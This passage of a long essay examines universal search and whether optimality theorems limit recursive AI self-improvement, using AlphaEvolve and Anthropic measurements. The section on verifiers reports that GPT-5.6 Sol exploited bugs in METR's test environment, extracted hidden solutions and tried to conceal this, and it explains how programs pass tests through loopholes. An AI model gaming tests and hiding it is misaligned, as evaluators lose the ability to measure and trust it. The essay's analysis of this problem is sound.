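rounded down. With γ = 0.8, this is 24 questions if P is 10^(-6) and 8 if P is 10^(-2). The number grows only with the logarithm of 1/P because one answer can eliminate many programs at once. But the bound counts questions, not computing time. The algorithm still has to sample a correct program, which takes about 1/P tries unless the new examples help the model.

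Chan and Cotterell tested six models on 1,114 Python functions, starting with one example of each. Using the algorithm instead of letting the model choose its own questions raised accuracy from 6.4% to 24.0% for Olmo3-7B and from 25.0% to 33.4% for Qwen2.5-32B, but lowered it from 23.9% to 17.0% for Ministral-8B.

One common problem was overconfidence. The most probable group of programs was correct far less often than its probability implied, so the algorithm often settled on a wrong program too soon. Levin search can recover from a bad bias by searching until a program passes, but only if its verifier rejects wrong programs.

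### Why the verifier becomes the weak point

In Levin's theorem, a solution is anything the verifier accepts. This is harmless in factoring, but a program may pass software tests through a loophole instead of solving the problem.

Suppose a sampled program is correct with probability p, and is wrong but passes the tests with probability q. The first program accepted is then correct with probability p/(p + q). If p is 10^(-6) and q is 10^(-8), this is 99%. Suppose a better model raises p to 10^(-2) but also raises q to 10^(-1). The search then takes about nine samples to find a program that passes, but that program is correct only 9% of the time. Retraining the model on accepted programs could raise q further.

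More tests help if they are representative. If the model gave a program probability 10^(-6) in advance and the program passes 1,000 randomly chosen tests, a bound that Chan and Cotterell use implies, with 95% confidence, that the program errs on at most about 1.7% of inputs. An ARC task has at most 10 example pairs, too few for the bound to limit such a program's error rate. At least one program in SOAR's combined vote produced the right answer on 57.25% of test tasks, but the vote selected that answer on only 52%.

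The bound also assumes that a program's output depends only on its input, so it doesn't cover a program that reads the stored answers or interferes with the test software. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, encountered this problem when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, the model exploited bugs in the test environment, extracted hidden solutions and then tried to conceal this. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same software.

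METR was trying to measure the model's 50% time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes a test of more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. The estimate depended on how METR scored the attempts that involved cheating:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon |
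|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours |
| Count as success | more than 270 hours |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, for the same model and attempts. Counting cheating as failure may understate the model's ability, because it might have solved some of those tasks without cheating. Counting cheating as success credits the model with tasks it didn't solve. Excluding those attempts removes much of the evidence about long tasks, and R&D World gives a confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours for the resulting estimate. METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement. It also disclosed that OpenAI had to approve its report before publication.

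The proofs that Hutter's algorithm requires would rule out this kind of loophole, but someone still has to write the specification. If the specification requires only that a sorting program return a list in increasing order, a program that always returns an empty list is provably correct.

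## Can a universal searcher speed itself up?

Levin search and Hutter's algorithm find fast programs for other tasks, but neither changes its own schedule. Levin search always gives program p a 2^(-l(p)) share of its time, and Hutter's algorithm always splits its time 10/10/80 among its three processes. A searcher that learned which programs to favor, or that replaced its schedule, could become far faster on one kind of problem. But this speed-up is bounded, and looking for a better searcher saves time only if enough work remains.

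### Every better searcher is already on the list

Suppose B is a better search method than Levin search. B is a program, so Levin search already runs it, with a 2^(-l(B)) share of the time. If B solves a problem in t steps, including the time to check the solution, Levin search solves it in at most 2^(l(B)) · t steps. A 200-bit search method can therefore beat Levin search by a factor of at most 2^200 on any problem, regardless of input size.

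Running B alongside the other programs can save time even within one search. Suppose the easiest direct solution is a 60-bit program that takes 2^10 steps, which bounds the search time at 2^70 steps. If B has 30 bits and finds an answer in 2^20 steps, the bound falls to 2^50, about a million times lower.

Hutter uses the same argument to compare SIMPLE, which schedules programs by their position in a list, with SEARCH. Suppose SEARCH were number 1,000 on SIMPLE's list. For the 20-bit program at number 500,000 in the earlier example, running SEARCH would cut SIMPLE's slowdown from 2^500,000 to roughly 2^1,020. But SIMPLE could still be 2^1,000 times slower than SEARCH. SIMPLE would also be no faster on the next problem, because SEARCH's share of the running time never increases, however often it succeeds.

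The argument is weaker for Hutter's algorithm, which needs a proof that its successor is correct. Because of Gödel's theorem, it can't switch to a successor that just searches more cleverly for proofs in the same formal system, but it could switch to one that relies on a weaker system whose reliability it can prove.

### The ceiling on the total speed-up

Let p be the fastest program for some class of search problems, such as factoring, and let t be the number of steps it needs to find an answer and have it checked. Levin search takes at most 2^(l(p)) · t steps, and no successor can finish sooner than p, so a successor can be at most 2^(l(p)) times faster than Levin search. Skipping the check raises this limit slightly, or doubles it if checking takes as long as finding the answer.

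The true limit may be much lower, because Levin search may solve the problem with a shorter program first. In the earlier example, a 20-bit program takes 1,000 steps and a 60-bit program takes 100, so Levin search needs at most about 10^9 steps. If no program takes fewer than 100 steps, a successor can be at most about 10^7 times faster, not 2^60 times.

The base-2 logarithm of the constant is the number of bits of information about p that the searcher lacks, which is log₂(1/P(p)) for a learned bias P. If P(p) = 2^(-40), the searcher lacks 40 bits, and each bit it learns halves the bound on its search time. Once it has learned all 40, P(p) = 1 and the search takes no longer than running p.

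Suppose the searcher learns 5 of the 40 bits in each round. Each round then makes it 32 (2^5) times faster, and the gains end after eight rounds. The table shows the bound on search time if p takes one microsecond.

| Rounds completed | Bits still lacking | Bound on search time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 12.7 days |
| 1 | 35 | 9.5 hours |
| 2 | 30 | 18 minutes |
| 4 | 20 | 1 second |
| 6 | 10 | 1 millisecond |
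| 8 | 0 | 1 microsecond |

Someone who measured only the speed would see it grow by the same factor eight times and then stop. The rounds would also get shorter. If each round takes one search, the first takes up to 12.7 days and the other seven take less than 10 hours in total. Accelerating progress is therefore no evidence that the ceiling is far away.

Real learning would be less regular. Once the search has found p, storing it and giving it half the search time on later problems removes 39 of the 40 missing bits at once. Gradual progress requires easier problems whose solutions have something in common with p.

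Changing the schedule without learning anything about p gains very little. The doubling version of Levin search has a bound only 4 times that of the side-by-side version, so a better schedule saves the equivalent of two bits. Solomonoff thought that probably no other search technique with "equivalent education and hardware" could have found a given solution faster.

For Hutter's algorithm, the corresponding limit on large inputs is a factor of 5 relative to the best proven time bound. On smaller inputs, a successor could avoid most of the long wait for a proof. In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) points out that part of this wait may be unnecessary, because Hutter's algorithm looks for programs that are correct on every input, even when the user needs the answer for only one.

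### New problems bring new missing bits

The ceiling applies separately to each class of problems. A searcher that already has the fastest factoring program may still lack 60 bits of information that would help it plan delivery routes. Learning those bits would speed up its search on route-planning problems.

Suppose a system faces 100 classes of problems and lacks 40 bits for each, but 25 of those bits are the same for every class, perhaps because they describe a subroutine that all the solutions use. After solving a problem from the first class, the system lacks only 15 bits for each of the others. If all the programs are equally fast, the remaining 99 searches together add less than a thousandth of a percent to the time the first one took. Without learning, the series would take 100 times as long.

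Those 25 shared bits can make the average search at most 2^25, or about 34 million, times faster, no matter how many classes follow. Further progress would require later solutions to share something else that the system hasn't learned yet.

In *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, the limit on learning similarly depends on how complex the source of the problems is, so the gains can continue indefinitely only if that complexity is effectively unlimited. Complexity alone isn't enough, because learning from one problem doesn't help with unrelated ones. At the opposite extreme, if the data come from running random programs on a universal computer, there is nothing to learn, because a fixed bias toward short programs already describes the source.

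### When looking for a better searcher pays

OOPS can search for better search procedures while working on a task, as it did when its Towers of Hanoi program changed the probabilities of its own later tokens. Schmidhuber argues that OOPS automatically exploits such changes if they speed up the current task. But these changes are temporary, and the rules for dividing time, doubling the time limit and undoing failed programs stay as Schmidhuber wrote them.

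Solomonoff planned a more lasting kind of improvement. In the second phase of his project, the machine would work on optimization problems with a deadline, including how to improve the probability distribution that guided its own searches. He expected this to let the system "significantly improve itself".

Whether such an improvement is worthwhile depends on how much work remains. Suppose a system spends S steps finding a searcher that is k times faster. If the remaining tasks would take W steps with the old searcher, they take W/k with the new one. The total, S + W/k, is less than W only if

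W > S/(1 − 1/k)

If S is a billion steps, a searcher twice as fast saves steps overall only if the old one has more than 2 billion steps of work left. The threshold is 11 billion steps for a searcher 10% faster, and just over a billion for one 1,000 times faster. Even an infinitely fast searcher saves no steps overall if the old one could finish the remaining work in fewer than S steps.

The attempt may also fail. If it succeeds with probability r, the system gains on average only if W is greater than S/(r(1 − 1/k)). For a searcher twice as fast and a 10% chance of success, W must be more than 20 times S.

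The work counted in S has to include testing. *Analysis of Algorithms and Partial Algorithms* (2016) describes IMPROVE, a procedure in which an algorithm searches for better versions of itself. Under certain conditions about what is provable, the resulting sequence of algorithms tends toward the best possible one. But checking whether a new version is better than the last takes extra work. For a universal searcher, this could mean running both versions on many trial problems.

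A faster searcher may also find its own successor faster. If each successor is k times faster than the last and equally easy to find, the costs form the series

S + S/k + S/k² + … = S/(1 − 1/k)

The ceiling rules out an endless series of doublings for any one class of problems, though for k = 2 the series would take only 2S steps. Even below the ceiling, later successors may be harder to find. If the search must find one more bit for each successor than for the last, the number of candidates doubles each time. This cancels the doubling in speed, so every round takes equally long. With two more bits each time, every round takes twice as long as the one before.

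*A Formulation of Recursive Self-Improvement and Its Possible Efficiency* (Wang, 2018) reports a more encouraging result for systems that repeatedly create software that is better at creating future software. In simulations of a restricted version, the time needed to find the best program grew only with the logarithm of the number of possible programs. For 2^40 programs, that would mean a time proportional to 40 instead of about a trillion.

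To achieve this, each step has to eliminate, on average, a fixed fraction of the remaining programs. A verifier that only accepts or rejects can't do this if all the programs are equally likely and only one is correct, because each failed test eliminates just one program. Wang's result therefore can't hold for every problem that Levin search can solve. It can hold only when testing one program also reveals something about the others.

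### Limiting the loss with a fixed split

In practice, nobody knows S, k or W in advance. A system that looked for a better searcher before starting its tasks might never start them, because it might never find one. It can avoid this by giving each activity a fixed share of its time. If it spends a fraction f of its time looking for a better searcher, its tasks take at most 1/(1 − f) times as long as they would alone.

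OOPS has a similar limit. Schmidhuber notes that once it has an optimal solver for all its tasks, it wastes at most half its future time searching for a faster one.

A permanent split also reduces the benefit of success, because the system keeps looking for further improvements after it has found one. The table shows how much work the system must have, as a multiple of S, before it saves time overall, assuming it finds only one better searcher.

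| Speed of the new searcher | All the time until it is found | Half the time, permanently | A tenth of the time, permanently |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times faster | 11 | never | never |
| 2 times faster | 2 | never | 11.25 |
| 10 times faster | 1.11 | 2.25 | 10.1 |
| 1,000 times faster | 1.001 | 2.0 | 10.0 |

If a system permanently reserves half its time for finding improvements to its searcher, a searcher twice as fast only makes up for the reserved time. Reserving a tenth makes small improvements more worthwhile, but the system then takes ten times as long to find them as it would if it did nothing else. No fixed share is best in every case, so a system might benefit from learning how to divide its time.

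### Schmidhuber's criticism of fixed methods

Schmidhuber objects that Levin's and Hutter's methods can't improve their own fixed code, so they always suffer from the same huge constants, which he puts at typically far more than 10^1000. He proposed the Gödel machine, which can rewrite any part of its code, including its proof searcher and the way it divides its time, once it has proved that the change is more useful than keeping the current code. Its initial proof searcher is a form of Levin search, so finding the first such proof may take extremely long. Schmidhuber wrote in *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* (2006) that no practical implementation existed yet.

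## What do the optimality theorems imply about recursive self-improvement in AI?

The optimality theorems imply very little about how fast AI can improve itself. They compare running times up to constants, on a fixed class of problems with a verifier or a proof. AI research has no complete verifier, its tasks keep changing, and most of its measured gains are in constants. People have drawn both optimistic and pessimistic conclusions from the theorems and from complexity theory more generally, but measurements are more informative. AI systems have made some steps of AI research many times faster, though a rough estimate from September 2026 suggests that the feedback isn't yet strong enough to sustain itself.

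### If we know an optimal solver, does only engineering remain?

Levin search is completely specified, and no other method can beat it on search problems by more than a constant factor. This may seem to imply that the theory of problem solving is finished and that building a self-improving AI only requires reducing the constant.

*From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) lists this kind of search as one of two basic routes to recursive self-improvement. The system considers every string of source code up to some length and selects one it can prove is an improvement. Yampolskiy calls the method theoretically optimal and guaranteed to find a better program if one exists, but infeasible in practice.

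The guarantee covers only improvements that have a proof, and a proof needs an exact definition of "better". For a sorting program, "the same output in fewer steps" is enough. For a general-purpose AI, nobody has such a definition. Yampolskiy points out that a change may help such a system in one area and harm it in another, which makes it hard to say whether the new version is an improvement. He suggests IQ tests for machines as an approximation, but a higher score wouldn't prove that the new version is better.

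Levin search needs only a way to test candidate solutions, but the time spent testing counts toward its bound. Suppose that a useful change to an AI system's training code takes 40 bits to describe, and that testing each candidate means training a small model for an hour. The bound is then 2^40 hours, or about 125 million years. To shorten this to a week, someone has to know which changes are worth trying. The inference fails because that knowledge is not just an engineering detail.

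Yampolskiy's other route to self-improvement is a system with enough scientific skill to design and test its own replacement. He says the field's fundamental open problem is whether any system can deliberately invent a more capable one. Levin's theorem doesn't help answer this, because its guarantee comes from trying every possible program.

### If only constants can improve, must self-improvement be weak?

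The same theorem also supports a pessimistic inference about self-improvement. Levin search already has the best order of growth, so its successors can be faster only by a constant factor, which limits the total speed-up on any one class of problems.

But a constant factor can be very large. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that better algorithms cut the training needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. The target stayed the same, so in the theory's terms this is only a constant-factor gain. A factor of 700 is about 2^9.5, or 9.5 bits, whereas the constants in universal search can easily run to hundreds of bits.

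The premise also applies only to a system that already runs Levin search, and no AI system in practical use does. A system that multiplies matrices by the schoolbook method can still lower the order of growth of its running time by discovering Strassen's algorithm.

Yampolskiy gives an example where the pessimistic conclusion is right. A supercompiler is a program that rewrites other programs to make them faster. As an illustration, applying it to its own code might make it 20% faster the first time, 3% faster the second time and no faster after a few more rounds. Each round speeds up the supercompiler but adds no new ways to optimize code, so it soon exhausts its methods, whereas a system that learns new methods can improve further.

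### Does complexity theory limit every self-improver?

The writer Ramez Naam argued that designing intelligence is probably too hard for runaway improvement to occur. In an example quoted in Gwern's essay *Complexity no Bar to AI*, Naam supposed that designing an AI twice as intelligent takes four times as much work. He concluded that an AI twice as intelligent as its human designers could then design only an AI 70% as intelligent as itself.

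This figure doesn't fit the example, because it is based on the assumption that designers can only match their own intelligence, and here they have built something twice as intelligent as themselves. If the AI does twice as much work as they did in the same time, its successor will be √2 (about 1.41) times as intelligent as the AI. If the human team's intelligence is 1, successive generations reach 2, 2.83, 3.36, 3.67 and so on, approaching 4.

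Progress still levels off, as in most of the scenarios in Naam's follow-up post, but here the reason is that every generation has the same time and hardware and starts its design from scratch. With ten times as much hardware, the limit would be 40 instead of 4.

In Gwern's reconstruction of the general argument, the first premise is that most tasks that matter to an intelligent agent belong to hard complexity classes, so even the best agent can solve only slightly larger problems than its rivals. The other premises are that solving slightly larger problems brings slightly greater rewards, and that these rewards have only small long-term consequences. Gwern accepts that the conclusion follows but considers each premise questionable or false.

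The first premise relies on worst-case reasoning. The traveling salesman problem is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP. Yet people have found the shortest tour of 85,900 cities, and by 2007 they had a tour of 1,904,711 cities within 0.0474% of the shortest possible length. Real instances are often easier than the worst case, and a nearly optimal answer is often good enough. People can also change the problem, for example by putting barcodes on a warehouse floor so that a robot with poor vision can find its way.

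Whether a better agent can solve only slightly larger problems depends on the method it uses. In the same time, a computer a million times faster can increase n by only about 20 if the method takes 2^n steps, but can handle inputs 1,000 times larger if it takes n² steps. Levin search's running time grows exponentially with the length of the solution. For the argument that better agents gain little to hold, nearly every important task would have to scale that way, even for the best approximate methods.

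Yampolskiy is more cautious than Naam or Gwern. He expects ordinary self-improvement to make easy gains first, then fewer and smaller ones, but he leaves open whether recursive self-improvement has an upper limit. His definition excludes gains from extra hardware, because a system that buys more memory gets faster but no better at improving itself. Gwern includes such gains because he is interested in how much AI could affect the world. A system could therefore fail to meet Yampolskiy's definition and still become far more powerful by running on a million processors.

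Complexity theory sets some limits. If P is not equal to NP, no self-improving system will solve all satisfiability problems in polynomial time, but neither will people. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson notes, in a passage that Gwern quotes, that robots could defeat humanity without solving such problems in general, as long as their imperfect heuristics were better than ours.

### Can proofs by enumeration teach us anything about intelligence?

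Some people dismiss universal search as irrelevant to intelligence because its optimality proofs don't show how to solve any particular problem. If a fast method for satisfiability exists, Levin search will use it, but the theorem doesn't show what makes the formulas tractable. We learn much more about that from an algorithm that exploits a known pattern in the formulas, although its inventor can rarely prove that no better algorithm exists.

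This criticism is right that the theorems don't show how to find a good bias, which is most of the difficulty. But researchers can still learn from the proofs. Levin tree search replaced the list of all programs with a learned policy, kept a version of the proof, and gave researchers a quantity to minimize in training. The theorems also show that a better bias can save far more time than a better schedule.

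A program found by search need not be a mystery either, because people can read its code and sometimes prove it correct.

### What AlphaEvolve improved

AlphaEvolve, a program search that Google has applied to its own AI infrastructure, shows what kinds of gains are possible in practice. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the system stores programs, uses language models to modify the better ones, and scores the results with an automated evaluator. High-scoring programs then appear in later prompts. Unlike Levin search, it has no guarantee of finding a solution within a given time.

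The table lists the main results. A kernel is a small routine that performs one heavy calculation on a chip, and FlashAttention is a kernel widely used in language models.

| Improvement | Size of the gain | Kind of gain |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix multiplication kernel in Gemini, Google's language model | 23% faster | Constant factor |
| Gemini's training time | 1% shorter | Constant factor |
| FlashAttention kernel | Up to 32.5% faster | Constant factor |
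| Data center scheduling | 0.7% of Google's computing capacity recovered | Constant factor |
| Multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers | 48 multiplications instead of 49 | Constant factor if used once, better growth rate if used repeatedly |

The first four results are Google's measurements of its own systems. Anyone with the formulas can check the last one by multiplying them out.

Saving one multiplication in 49 cuts the total by about 2%, according to a programming forum thread, *New 4x4 algorithm found*. But applying the algorithm repeatedly to blocks, as in Strassen's method, lowers the exponent from 2.807 to about 2.792. For matrices with about a million rows (4^10), this saves 19% of the multiplications.

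Dupont and colleagues also used AlphaEvolve to improve the bound on ω, the exponent of matrix multiplication, in August 2026. That result improves only the growth rate. Even if the constants stayed the same, it would save only about 0.2% of the work for matrices with a million rows, and the methods are faster only for matrices too large to occur in practice. The 23% gain in one kernel is far more useful in practice, although it doesn't count in asymptotic theory because it changes only a constant factor.

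The kernel result also shows the limits of speeding up one step. A kernel that is 23% faster takes about 19% less time. Since Gemini's training time fell by only 1%, the kernel must originally have taken about 5% of that time. Even an infinitely fast kernel would therefore have shortened training by only about 5%.

AlphaEvolve uses Gemini models, so this gain feeds back into the system that produced it. But halving the training time would take 69 successive gains of 1%.

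AlphaEvolve also depends on people to define the goal. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), the user typically supplies the evaluator. Supplying one can be quick when the goal is clear. Google DeepMind tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open mathematical problems and set up most of the experiments within hours. The system matched the best known solution in about 75% of cases and improved on it in 20%. But *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months finding the constraints and scoring rules that would guide the system to valid solutions.

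Later claims come mainly from Google and its customers. Pushmeet Kohli of Google says that over the past year AlphaEvolve has made the company's infrastructure more efficient and helped customers improve their machine learning models. Google Cloud says the payments company Klarna used AlphaEvolve to train its models twice as fast. That speedup would be another constant-factor gain, and its importance depends partly on how inefficient the original code was.

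Many systems besides AlphaEvolve need a good evaluator. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, surveyed 1,250 papers and found that self-improvement works best where a reliable program can check the results, as in mathematics and coding. Nearly all the papers are about systems that improve against a fixed outside standard, rather than systems that also change their own standard of success. One person sorted the papers, and most were only months old, so the survey is better evidence of what researchers are working on than of which methods will last.

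### Fifty-two times faster on one task

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports the largest speed-up on a single research task. As a test, Anthropic gives each new Claude model code that trains a small AI model, and Claude has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks.

In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview was making it about 52 times faster. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. The training task doesn't change, so this is again a constant-factor gain. Anthropic warns that the result depends heavily on how much the original code can be improved, and that it doesn't represent a real-world training speed-up.

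Anthropic's other measurements cover more of the research process, but they are harder to interpret:

- **Code.** In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged 8 times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.
- **Staff estimates.** In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that Mythos Preview let them produce about 4 times as much as they would without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.
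- **A complete project.** Claude agents studied how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. They closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's potential, compared with 23% for two researchers working for about a week. The agents used 800 hours in total and about $18,000 of computing. But people chose the problem and the scoring method, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models.
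- **Choosing the next step.** On 129 occasions when a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour, another Claude model preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time. On 127 occasions when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

Anthropic reported all these figures itself and has a commercial interest in them, but it has also reported limits. In July 2026, it concluded that its newer model, Claude Opus 5, was not close to substituting for its research scientists and engineers. The model also did not cross the company's threshold for dramatic acceleration attributable to AI. This is compatible with a 52-fold speed-up on one task, because most research consists of other work.

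### How bottlenecks limit the overall speed-up

Suppose a share s of the work becomes k times faster and the rest takes as long as before. The whole project then becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

This formula is known as Amdahl's law. The table shows the overall speed-up for different shares of the work.

| Share of the work that becomes faster | 3 times faster | 52 times faster | Infinitely fast |
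|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.07 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| 50% | 1.5 | 1.96 | 2 |
| 90% | 2.5 | 8.5 | 10 |
| 99% | 2.9 | 34 | 100 |

If optimizing code takes up 10% of a project, raising the speed-up on that part from 3-fold to 52-fold makes the whole project only about 3% faster. A 52-fold speed-up would have to apply to at least 51% of the work to double the project's speed.

Anthropic has already encountered this problem. As Claude wrote more code, human review became a new bottleneck.

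The formula assumes that researchers keep doing the same mix of work, which they may not. When an activity takes less effort, they can do more of it. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one type of error by a factor of 1,000. The supervising engineer estimated that this would have taken a person four years, and Anthropic says it wouldn't have happened without AI. The formula leaves out the value of this extra work. How much such work speeds up AI progress depends on whether it can replace scarce resources, such as the computing power needed for experiments.

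Cunningham and colleagues apply similar reasoning to algorithms. Suppose training needs two processes with efficiencies A₁ and A₂, and their computing costs add up. The overall efficiency A is then given by

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

If both processes start out equally efficient, improving only the second can at most double A. AI that is good at improving one kind of algorithm may therefore cause a brief spurt of progress. Some algorithms also have little room for improvement. A kernel that already runs at 50% of the maximum possible efficiency can become at most twice as fast.

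A related possibility is that AI gets rapidly better at tasks whose results can be checked quickly and reliably, including some parts of AI research, while its broader abilities improve more slowly. Progress on research benchmarks would then accelerate without a similar acceleration in the rest of the economy.

### Are the feedback loops strong enough?

Cunningham and colleagues use the term self-sustaining acceleration for progress that keeps speeding up without any growth in outside inputs, such as human researchers and computing power. In their main calculation, this happens if the product of three quantities is greater than 1:

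1. **The return to research.** This is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. They estimate that both have roughly tripled each year, which gives a value of 1.
2. **The effect of AI capabilities on research effort.** This is the proportional increase in effective research effort for each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many AI benchmarks.
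3. **The effect of better algorithms on capabilities.** They estimate this at 6.5, so a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency adds about 0.065 points to the index.

The second quantity therefore has to be at least 1/6.5, or about 15% per point. To estimate its actual value, Cunningham and colleagues spread the fourfold gain from Anthropic's staff poll over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. This gives about 9% per point, below the threshold. At 15% per point, productivity would have risen about ninefold.

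The comparison is rough, partly because the poll was about Mythos Preview, not Opus 4.8. The fourfold gain is also self-reported and probably too high, so the true value may be well below 9%. But the effect seems to be growing as models improve, so an average over the whole period may understate its current strength.

The threshold is uncertain too. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, but they also cite an estimate of a tenfold annual increase for the full process of developing a model. With that estimate and everything else unchanged, the threshold falls to about 7%, below the 9% figure. Faster growth in research effort would raise the threshold. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months.

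In an informal note, two of the paper's coauthors at METR called the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

We also can't settle the question just by watching how fast AI improves. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models how an improvement in one generation of AI affects the next. It concludes that this feedback can become self-amplifying before any acceleration is visible, and that progress can be rapid without self-amplifying feedback.

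Even self-amplifying feedback need not lead to an explosion in which capabilities approach infinity within a finite time. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) argues that such an explosion would require the time for each round of improvement to shrink rapidly toward zero. That can't happen if every round includes a training run with a fixed minimum length, however quickly AI writes the code.
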